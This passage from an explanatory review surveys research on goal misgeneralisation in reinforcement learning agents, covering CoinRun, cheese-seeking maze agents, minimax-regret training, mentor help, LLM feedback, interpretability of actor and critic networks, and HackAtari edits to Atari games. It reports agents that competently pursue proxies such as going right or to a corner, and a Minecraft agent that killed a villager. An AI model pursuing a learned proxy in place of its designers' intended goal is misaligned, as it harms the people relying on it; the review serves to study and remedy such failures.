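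It is also unclear whether the agent was capable of the intended goal. Shah and colleagues say that it could in principle have noticed its losses and looked for the right order, but the original team found that it could not solve the task without a partner. Another agent from the same project did learn to find the order by trial and error when it was trained only in a small, simple world. The team trained the agent that Shah and colleagues tested in worlds that became harder as the agent improved. In a simpler experiment, this method had prevented agents from learning to find the order alone. The tested agent may therefore have lacked the skill to explore, and under the stricter definition its failure with the anti-expert would partly be one of capability.

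Another experiment by the same team avoids this problem. The partner took a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed it into the mistakes. By then the agent had seen the right order, so it did not need to explore. In other trials, it continued on a correct route after its partner had left, so it also had the necessary memory. This is better evidence of a wrong goal than the test with a partner that is wrong from the start, though the published plot shows only one episode.

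The team also added random noise, which the agent had never met in training, to the movements of a correct partner. The agent could follow the partner with up to 50% noise and remember the route with up to 30%. This is good evidence that its skill is robust, but it doesn't show what its goal is, because following a clumsy partner that knows the order is still a sensible way to earn points. Following and scoring conflict only when the partner heads for the wrong spheres.

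Bhoopchand and colleagues find the behaviour unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect partners. They suggest adding noisy partners and partners with other objectives, so that the agent learns when to trust a demonstration and when to explore by itself.

### Scoring a failure of degree

The anti-expert test is easy to score because the two goals are almost completely opposed. In the other three environments, the goals overlap. An agent needs some keys to open chests and some shields to survive the monsters, and it can't earn anything in the forest without chopping trees, so the tester has to measure how far the agent goes beyond what the intended goal requires.

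Affinity suggests a way to do this in other games. Suppose that, once the monsters are gone, an agent with the intended goal picks up 4 shields by accident and an agent trained only to collect shields picks up 24. An agent that picks up 14 is then halfway between them. In Monster Gridworld, the agents trained on longer episodes provide the lower reference value. The upper value would have to come from an agent trained only to collect shields, which Shah and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

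Even with both reference values, a score of one half could have several causes. Every trained agent might have a moderate preference for shields, or half of them might have a strong preference and the rest none. These cases are harder to tell apart because Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. Their published videos support a partial preference, because they show a 25-step agent that only partly switches from shields to apples. A third possibility is an agent that wants only shields but is bad at reaching them. A tester could check for this by measuring whether the agent takes short routes to whatever it collects.

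Partial failures also fit poorly with one of Shah and colleagues' criteria, that the agent should score nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. An agent in the middle of the spectrum is not nearly optimal at collecting either apples or shields. It might be nearly optimal for a goal in which a shield is worth, say, half an apple, but if the tester can choose this exchange rate after seeing the behaviour, almost any mixture will seem to serve some goal. It would be fairer to estimate the rate on some boards and use it to predict the agent's choices on others, as Brown and Young did with their pairs of objects.

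## How much variation in training changes the result

Most of the tests so far compare an agent's behaviour before and after the experimenter breaks the link between some element and reward. If the agent fails, the new levels may be too hard, or this kind of network may be unable to learn the intended goal. The experimenter can largely rule out these explanations by training a series of agents on levels that break the link to different degrees, keeping everything else the same, and giving all the agents the same test.

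If an agent passes the test after training with a small share of varied levels, then the test levels are not too hard, and the network and training method can produce an agent with the intended goal. The agent that failed without varied levels lacked something they provide. This could still be a skill, because a mouse that always runs to one corner gets little practice at running anywhere else. But the smaller the share of varied levels, the less practice they provide, and the more likely it is that they changed the agent's goal.

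Graded experiments also give indirect evidence about whether a failure meets Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires that the failing agent could quickly learn to do what the designers wanted. The evidence is indirect because the agent that passes was trained differently from the start. Training the failing agent a little further, as Armstrong and colleagues did in CoinRun, tests the requirement more directly.

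### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying only the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran to the end without the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. If the share was counted by level, 2% is about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels. So the network could learn to pursue coins, and a small share of such levels was enough for it to do much better.

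In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post about an earlier version of the results, adamShimi read the chart as showing that 2% randomisation cut goal failures to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as randomisation increased. He guessed that agents with some experience of misplaced coins learn that they should do something more complicated than go right, but aren't yet competent enough to do it.

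Another explanation is the way the experimenters counted failures. Suppose that in 10 of 100 test levels the coin lies on a dangerous ledge. An agent that ignores coins runs past all 10, which adds 10 goal failures. An equally skilled agent that wants the coin tries for all 10 and dies in 5, which adds 5 capability failures. The second agent appears less competent only because it attempts something harder. The 2022 version of the paper largely avoids this problem because it counts capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal failures on the test levels.

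Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and they varied the size of this region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

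If the cheese is placed at random in a region of 2 by 2 squares in the upper right corner, it will be away from the corner square in about three quarters of the mazes, so an agent that goes to the corner and stays there will do badly. An agent that goes to the upper right and then looks for cheese nearby will still do well. Moving the cheese slightly in every training level can therefore replace one proxy with another that is nearly as bad.

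Shah and colleagues also varied the range of coin positions in CoinRun, but there a small amount of variation was enough to change the result. They trained agents with the coin placed at random in the last part of the level and tested them with the coin anywhere. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% learned to fetch coins throughout the level. Coin positions came in steps of 10%, so this agent had probably trained with coins in only three horizontal positions, including the very end.

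The difference between the games may come from what the agents see. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so the upper right is easy to recognise. In CoinRun the screen scrolls, and a coin at 80% of the level's length may look much like a coin halfway along. An agent that learns to approach the coin in one place would then probably approach it elsewhere too. Neither study tested this explanation.

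In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which element to vary. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with more varied training as a remedy is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they deploy a system. They point out that people often fail to do so even in image classification.

### Three mazes with an adjustable mix

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a fuller set of graded experiments in three environments, including the corner maze described earlier. Each environment has one generator for ordinary levels and another that produces mostly distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. A fraction α of the training levels comes from the second generator. The tested values of α range from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points. After training, every agent is tested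 on a batch of 256 levels from the second generator.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

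The last column shows *domain randomisation*, the standard method, which draws new training levels at random from the mix. The agents' scores on the test levels fell when the shares were below roughly those in the table.

In the dish environment, an episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can't fetch the cheese. In the keys environment, the mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because each chest uses up a key. The classification of these levels is approximate, since a level with 10 keys may happen to have them all on the shortest route to the chests.

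In the two cheese environments, training lasted 200 million steps and used batches of 256 levels for 128 steps each, or about 1.6 million levels in total. A 1% share is therefore about 16,000 levels, and the smallest positive share is about 16 levels. The agents that failed in the corner environment with α at 1% had trained on thousands of mazes with cheese away from the corner and still mostly ignored the cheese.

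As in the corner maze, high proxy scores show that the failing agents in the other two environments were still competent. In the keys environment, where a proxy score is hard to define, the paper uses the average number of keys the mouse is carrying. No test level has more than three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys is probably collecting too many.

Some test levels are unsolvable, including about 7% of the distinguishing corner levels, so the reference agents trained with α at 1 show what score is attainable. The reference agents in the keys environment had never trained with few keys and many chests, and they did worse on the ordinary levels.

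The thresholds depend on details unrelated to the two goals, such as how the maze is encoded. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, each marking where one kind of object is. In the main dish experiments, six identical grids showed the dish and one showed the cheese, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy. When the dish also had one grid, even domain randomisation was somewhat robust at small values of α, but extra grids made it much more likely to fail. The 1% threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many such levels another agent would need, even in the same maze.

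Longer training also changed the result, but only slightly. In the dish environment with α at 0.1%, agents trained by domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, 1,500 million steps of domain randomisation did not match what most of the paper's other methods achieved in 200 million.

Another experiment combined the two kinds of grading. In the distinguishing levels of the training mix, the cheese appeared only within a square around the top left corner, while in the test levels it could appear anywhere. Domain randomisation scored poorly for every size of square, which is consistent with Langosco and colleagues' finding that cheese close to the corner does little to correct the proxy.

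### Why training can ignore rare levels

The paper's Theorem 1 explains why a small share α may have no effect. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels, but never finds it exactly. The theorem therefore assumes that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the highest, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, one of these acceptable policies is optimal for the proxy throughout deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC. Here β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment, and some policy optimal for the proxy loses at least C on each of them.

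The proof adds up what the proxy costs in training. On ordinary levels it costs nothing, because every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. On a distinguishing level it can cost at most 1. With V for expected return under the intended goal and Λ for the training mix,

$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 \;=\; \alpha$$

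If α is 0.01, ignoring the cheese therefore lowers average return by at most 0.01. Suppose the best possible agent averages 0.95 on both ordinary and distinguishing levels. An agent that is just as good on ordinary levels but never gets the cheese on distinguishing levels averages 0.9405 in training, a difference that would be hard to see on a training curve. The same agent scores 0 on a test made up only of distinguishing levels.

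The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the agent collects some cheese by accident and loses only 0.5 on an average distinguishing level, the share could be twice ε and training could still produce that agent. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the theorem shows only what training may produce. The dish experiment shows how much a network's biases can matter. Longer training has roughly the effect we would expect if ε shrinks as training continues.

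### Training against the worst levels

The paper's proposed remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed mix and train against the levels where the agent does worst compared with what is possible. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose the cheese is 11 steps away and each step after the first multiplies its value by 0.999. The best return is then 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, and a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a regret of about 0.99. If walls completely surround the cheese, every policy earns 0 and has a regret of 0.

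In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels to maximize the agent's expected regret, and the agent tries to minimize that maximum. Theorem 2 shows that if a policy's maximum expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return is within ε of the best on any deployment distribution over the same levels. This guarantee doesn't depend on the share α. A mouse that ignores misplaced cheese can't satisfy the criterion, because the adversary could choose only levels with misplaced cheese, which would raise the regret from about 0.01 to nearly 1.

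The proof relies on the policy seeing the whole level. A single policy could then, in principle, play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on any distribution, including the one in deployment. The paper also proves the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every distribution meets the minimax criterion.

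The guarantee is weaker if the adversary is imperfect or part of the level is hidden. When the adversary's levels fall short of the maximum regret by up to η, the bound becomes ε + η. If two levels look the same but require opposite moves, no policy can avoid regret in both. Once an agent can do no better against the adversary, the objective doesn't reward it for improving on easier levels. Even with full information, the criterion is hard to meet, because an agent that is excellent on average may still have high regret in a few difficult mazes. The theorem doesn't show that any practical training method will meet this criterion.

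An adversary that simply minimised the agent's return would not work, because it could choose unsolvable levels. The paper also tested this kind of adversary in the corner environment. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's collection were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents performed badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they seldom received any reward to learn from.

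### How the adversary finds rare levels

No program can search every possible maze for the one with the highest regret, so the paper uses two practical methods. *Robust prioritised level replay* keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the training mix and estimates the agent's regret on them without training. In others it trains the agent on levels from the collection and updates their estimates. New levels replace those in the collection with lower estimated regret.

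This makes rare levels more common in training. If α is 0.001, a batch of 256 new levels contains a distinguishing one only about a quarter of the time. But once the agent is good at ordinary levels, their regret is low, and a level with misplaced cheese has higher regret by comparison. The method keeps that level and trains the agent on it repeatedly until the agent learns to reach the cheese. Under domain randomisation, the agent would train on that level only once.

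The second method, *ACCEL*, also makes edited copies of levels the agent has trained on, with 12 small changes to each. In the main experiments, the edits to a corner maze could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting square, but they couldn't move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a level that already had misplaced cheese, but it couldn't create such a level by editing one with the cheese in the corner.

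In almost every case, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. In the corner environment, both methods prevented the failure with α at 1%, where domain randomisation failed, and some versions worked at lower values of α. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested. At the lowest of these, domain randomisation would have drawn about 16 distinguishing levels out of 1.6 million.

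The agents in each comparison learned from the same number of steps, but the adversaries needed additional trial episodes to estimate regret. In the cheese environments, a run with an adversary took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation. The extra computation can't easily explain the advantage, because several times as much ordinary training in the dish environment didn't produce the same result.

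When α was 0, the adversaries in the main experiments had no distinguishing levels to find, and the agents misgeneralised. In a further experiment, ACCEL could move the cheese freely or swap the numbers of keys and chests. It then filled its collection with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even with α at 0. This is encouraging, but the designers had let the editor change exactly the elements that mattered, and an editor that could only rearrange walls would never have revealed the problem.

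### When the adversary is misled

An adversary also needs the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible return for each level. The paper's exact method computes this return with a program written for each environment. In the cheese mazes, the program finds the shortest path, and in the keys environment it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. Such a program is rarely available for more complicated tasks, so the paper also tests a general estimate, which replaces the best possible return with the highest return any attempt has achieved on that level so far.

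This estimate is too low if no attempt has gone well. Suppose an agent always opens one chest in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests and wastes the rest of its time on keys. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0 because its best attempt is no better than its average. In an ordinary level, where chests are plentiful, the same agent may average 2.5 chests and sometimes open 3, which gives an estimate of 0.5. The adversary would therefore choose the ordinary level over the one that reveals the wrong goal.

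In the keys environment, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used estimated regret. The paper suggests that the estimate was poor because high returns rarely occur by chance when chests are scarce, and that the adversary's greater freedom to edit levels made the effects of this error worse. A bad result under adversarial training can therefore come from a poor estimate of regret, even when the agent could have learned the intended goal.

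The paper assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, and this assumption also matters more with an adversary. Domain randomisation rarely samples these levels, so a mistake in their reward might do little harm, but an adversary selects them as often as it can. If a bug rewarded the mouse for touching a wall in certain unusual mazes, a mouse that went for the cheese would have high regret there under the faulty reward, and the adversary would train it to touch the wall. The paper suggests that future methods might treat the goal as uncertain in such rare levels.

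Another assumption is that designers can train an agent on distinguishing levels once they have identified them. This is reasonable in a simulator, but some situations may arise only after deployment. The paper mentions asking an expert for help as one alternative for such cases.

### Scoring other remedies on the same tests

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with random coins, and the expert chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help. The agent asked when it seemed uncertain, for instance when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold set from its behaviour on the training levels.

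The agent scored higher than it did alone with every method that used its action probabilities to decide when to ask for help, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual observations, applied to either the screen or the network's internal activity, and this worked better than using action probabilities.

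They also tested an agent that asked the expert for help at random moments. When it asked equally often, it did clearly better than the methods based on action probabilities and about as well as those based on unusual observations. This changes how we should interpret the earlier improvement, because the expert pursues coins, so handing it some of the moves will raise the score even if the requests have nothing to do with the agent's mistakes. An agent that asks at random spreads its requests over the whole level, including the part before the coin, where help is still useful.

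To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate policy on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. It did far better than the other methods. A version that saw the screen asked for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and in none with it absent. The policy is an upper reference point rather than a practical remedy, because a designer who could train on the test levels could also train the agent there. The scores also measure the agent and expert together, and the agent alone would still run past the coin.

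Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to correct the agent's goal during training. They trained agents for 75 million steps in Langosco and colleagues' maze, with the cheese in an upper right region of size 1 to 10. One agent received the normal reward throughout. The other received it for the first two thirds of training, after which they used GPT-4 Turbo to analyze a sample of its paths. In 80% of queries, the response included the observation that the cheese and its location had always occurred together.

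Following this advice, the researchers placed the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 attempts. GPT-4 chose the better attempt in each of 1,800 pairs. It tended to favour whichever came second, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

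The second agent scored higher on mazes with random cheese when the training region had size 2 to 7 or 9, with the largest gain at size 4. The language model was much better at judging whether a path reached the cheese than at finding such a path. Given 100 paths, half of which reached the cheese, it judged 77% correctly, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of them needing three moves or fewer.

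Nait El Barj and Sautory describe their tests as zero-shot, meaning that the agent never trained on the test distribution. But the reward model learned from attempts in mazes with randomly placed cheese, like those in the test, so information about those mazes still reached the agent. They did not train the agent directly on such mazes because they wanted to imitate a case where the true reward is unavailable outside the original mazes. Without an agent that did train on them for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the possible improvement the feedback achieved.

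The language model's feedback brought no improvement when the region had size 1. At that size, the cheese was always in the corner during the agent's training, so even a reward model that correctly penalised going to an empty corner would never have applied the penalty.

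## Looking inside the network

Moving the coin can show that an agent is pursuing something other than the coin, but not whether its goal is to go right, touch the end wall or get far from its starting point. To narrow down the possibilities, researchers have edited the levels in other ways and measured what the network computes while the agent plays.

### Actor and critic

Most of the agents in these tests learned by PPO, which trains two components together. The *actor* is the policy, which picks the next action. The *critic* estimates the *value* of the current situation, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on. Training reduces the squared error of the critic's estimates, and it makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic had predicted. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the trained agent doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so the actor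 may do things that the critic rates as poor.

In Langosco and colleagues' agents, one convolutional network processes the picture, and the actor and the critic are two smaller networks on top of it. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 10-point coin has a discounted value of about 7.4 from 300 steps away and 9.5 from 50, so a good critic has to estimate how many steps away the coin is. The actor only has to choose a good next move, and when the coin is always on the right, that is usually to run or jump right.

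Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared separate actor and critic networks with a shared one in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In Procgen games, the separate critic's features held 35% more information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in, while the separate actor's held 20% less. The actor's features held 23% more information about which action led from one screen to the next, and the critic's held 48% less. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of their network, so they had less room to specialise, but the same training can still lead them to learn different features.

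### What raises the critic's estimate

Suppose the critic adds *w* points to its estimate when the end wall is in view and *c* points when a coin is in view. In ordinary CoinRun the wall and the coin appear together, so training determines only the sum *w* + *c*. A picture of the wall without a coin would reveal *w*, and a picture of a coin in the middle of a level would reveal *c*.

Langosco and colleagues ran essentially this test on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic's average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so *c* in the simple model was close to zero.

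The critic only predicts reward, so this doesn't directly show what the agent was pursuing. But its predictions were wrong in two places. A coin ahead should have raised the estimate, because even an agent that isn't pursuing coins runs into many of them. The estimate should have been low at the end of a level without a coin, because no reward was left nearby. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the end of the level rather than from the coin.

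### A wall the agent can walk through

If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, it would try to be at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. If the episodes were independent, its true rate of stopping is probably below 3%.

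The critic's estimates moved the other way. In a typical episode from the paper, the estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The actor then moved the agent away from that spot.

This is strong evidence against "go to the wall" as a description of what the actor does, and it supports "go right". However, training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn to stop there. An agent that had learned to approach the wall might overshoot it once the episode no longer ended there. Even so, "go right" predicts what happened without this extra explanation.

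The test doesn't separate "go right" from "get as far from the start as possible", because the agent still started on the left. A level with the start in the middle and open ground on both sides would help. If the agent always went right there, "go right" would be the better description, since going left would take it away from the start just as well.

Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They warn that an actor could learn the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function, so checking that the critic responds to the right object is not enough to show that the agent has the right goal.

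### The network that seemed to value the coin

A 2020 study of a CoinRun network, which Jacob Hilton worked on, had given a different impression. It used *attribution*, a family of methods that divide a network's output among the things that contributed to it. On ordinary levels, coins appeared to contribute positively to the critic's estimate. jbkjr and Langosco later ran the same published network on levels with moved coins. Like their own agent, it went past the coin to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident.

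The two findings are compatible. On ordinary levels the coin is always near the end wall, and a method that divides credit between them may give some to the coin even if the wall alone would have been enough. The critic may also have responded to coins only in their usual surroundings. Either way, inspecting the network only on training levels did not reveal the problem.

jbkjr and Langosco then applied the study's tools to levels with moved coins, and the coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. They also repeated its search for features, the patterns that a layer of the network responds to. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly picked out coins. On the new levels, coins turned up in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive.

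Hilton raised several objections in a comment on their post, including that the two versions of CoinRun don't match. The original, on which the network had trained, draws small grey squares in the top left of the screen to show how fast the character is moving, and the Procgen version doesn't. A network that receives one screen at a time has little other information about speed. So the test changed more than the position of the coin, and any difference inside the network might come from the missing squares.

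Hilton also objected that the group had used the test levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much each contributed. If the coin feature still contributed a little, but less than before, it might not have been selected and would then seem to have vanished. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the test levels.

Even a real drop in the coin's contribution would have two possible explanations. The lower layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, meaning that the network partly fails to recognise it. Or the upper layers might give the same response less weight, meaning that the network recognises the coin but uses it less. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture. He also said that the pictures used to illustrate a feature are the ones that activate it most, so a feature that gives coins only a small weight may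 still have coins in most of its pictures.

None of this affects the behavioural result. Hilton wrote that there was "no doubt" that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But the first analysis no longer supports the stronger claim that the network stops valuing the coin once it moves. The later test with 950 images avoids the selection problem because it compares the critic's output directly, without selecting features.

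In 2022, Langosco and colleagues also made new attribution maps, shading each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would change the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The direction of the effect was often hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so they relied only on the effect's size. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gives better evidence, because the effect of changing a pixel slightly may differ a lot from the effect of removing the coin.

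### The cheese the mouse passes by

An agent that ignores an object may fail to detect it, or may detect it and go elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigates this question in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right.

Mini and colleagues tested the mouse on about 5,000 mazes that had the cheese outside that region and contained a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so the cheese clearly influenced its behavior. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. It was more likely to go for cheese that was near the top right corner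 or near the decision square. Straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. An efficient planner would take only the steps into account, so seeing cheese nearby seems to attract the mouse in itself.

About halfway through, the network has turned the picture into 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese, even when it was far from the training region. So the network still represents the cheese in places where the mouse often ignores it, and a failure to detect the cheese is a poor explanation for the mouse's trips to the corner.

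To check that the rest of the network uses these channels, they replaced the 11 grids with grids recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in that different maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero.

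Another check gave weaker support for the idea that the cheese channels track the cheese's position. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing these channels' grids with grids from mazes with cheese in random places changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese channels respond to the cheese's position, but much of their effect seems to come from something else. The changes are small partly because most squares in a maze offer only one sensible move.

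Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by raising just one of 32,768 numbers, at a chosen place in one channel. The mouse then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. The average probability of each correct step on the direct route was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These probabilities are per step, so at 0.647 the mouse would complete a direct route of ten steps only about 1% of the time, though it could still get there after some hesitation. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

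Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of a goal, but they could equally be a record of where the cheese is, which the mouse would need whatever its goal. One of their experiments suggests the latter. When they subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, the mouse usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but adding the same difference didn't make it pursue the cheese more strongly.

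### From seeing the cheese to choosing a direction

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels correspond to a direction, such as "go up" or "go right". At decision squares where the "go right" channel was strongly active, the mouse went right 98% of the time, whether or not the cheese was in its training region. Right led to the cheese in all of these cases when the cheese was in that region, but in only about a third when it was elsewhere, with the rest leading to the corner. The post notes that distance may explain part of this difference, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in its training region.

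The network seems to lose the cheese's position somewhere between the middle layers, which mark it, and the last convolutional layer, which often points to the corner instead. The final layers then competently steer the mouse toward the indicated location. This is close to what one would expect from a network with the wrong goal but intact skills.

The post also reports a test in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. Switching off the "go up" channel raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but not that the change repaired the goal, because the mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right. With the cheese at the top, the same change would probably make the mouse find it less often.

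### Why a coin might be missing

Trinh and colleagues concluded the opposite about a CoinRun agent, that its features don't represent the coin at all. One of their policies for requesting help received only the agent's internal features, not the screen. It asked for help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and tended to ask near ledges.

Training could explain the difference, because the mouse had to locate cheese within a region of 25 squares, while the CoinRun agent could succeed without ever looking for the coin. The behavior of the maze agents trained with the two smallest regions, 1 and 2 squares a side, fits this explanation, since they did not pursue cheese outside the top right. Looking for cheese channels in those agents would be a good test.

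But the evidence that the coin is missing is indirect. The policy did very well by asking near ledges, so it could gain little from using faint information about the coin, even if that information was there. Information can also fade as it passes through a network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, examines an agent trained on Heist, where the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. A simple classifier could identify the current target from the activity of a middle layer with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.8% in the second-to-last layer and to about chance in the last. A search of the late layers alone could therefore miss information that the network represents earlier.

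The thesis reports that some channels in the first layer each detected a particular object, such as the blue key. In later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all the objects, but at different levels. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, where keys were useless, the agent still went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Someone looking for a "blue key channel" only in the later layers would probably have found none and might have concluded that the agent wasn't targeting the blue key. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made the agent go for the green key in 94% of trials. Large changes like this push a network into states it never enters by itself, so they may affect behavior through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses.

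### When the diagnosis is still unclear

Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The agent trained in a small grid with the goal always at the top right and lava always in the same place. Reading the tree showed, before any test, that the policy would not cope with changes, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck is not skilfully pursuing any goal, and a memorised route would explain the failure just as well.

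In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a network with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft and usually begins by chopping down the nearest tree. They put a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and boxed it in with invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and attribute it to the agent mistaking the villager for a tree trunk. If that is right, the agent may still have been trying to collect wood, and the fault lies in what it recognised. Comparing the network's activity in front of the villager and in front of a real trunk could show whether it tells them apart.

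The same study also shows the risk of relying on single episodes. On the first attempt at another experiment, the researchers gave the agent enough logs to build a crafting table, but it threw them away and went to find trees. They ran more than 500 further episodes before they saw this again.

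## Editing existing video games

CoinRun and the mazes come with a program that generates their levels, so an experimenter can move a coin by changing one of the program's rules. Most commercial video games have no such program, but researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have run similar tests by altering games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, while an agent plays.

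The Arcade Learning Environment, the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning, is made up of Atari 2600 games. Agents can outscore human experts on these games, but researchers usually train and test an agent on the same unchanged game. A high score therefore shows little about what the agent relies on.

### Overwriting the memory

The source code of the games is proprietary, so outsiders can't edit the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the game's working memory instead. Earlier projects had worked out which memory cells hold which facts about the objects on screen. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing 0 into all of them turns every car black.

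Finding the right cell can take some care. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step.

HackAtari began with 50 variants of 16 games. It had more than 224 variants of more than 33 games by the time Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Some variants change only colours, while others remove enemies, add gravity or swap one maze for another. HackAtari can't change anything the game keeps outside its working memory, such as the ladder positions in Kangaroo.

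### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The game ends when one side has 21 points. The agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

In Pong, the computer moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball's height, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's height almost perfectly. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the two over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent that keeps its own paddle level with the opponent's will usually be in the right place to return the ball.

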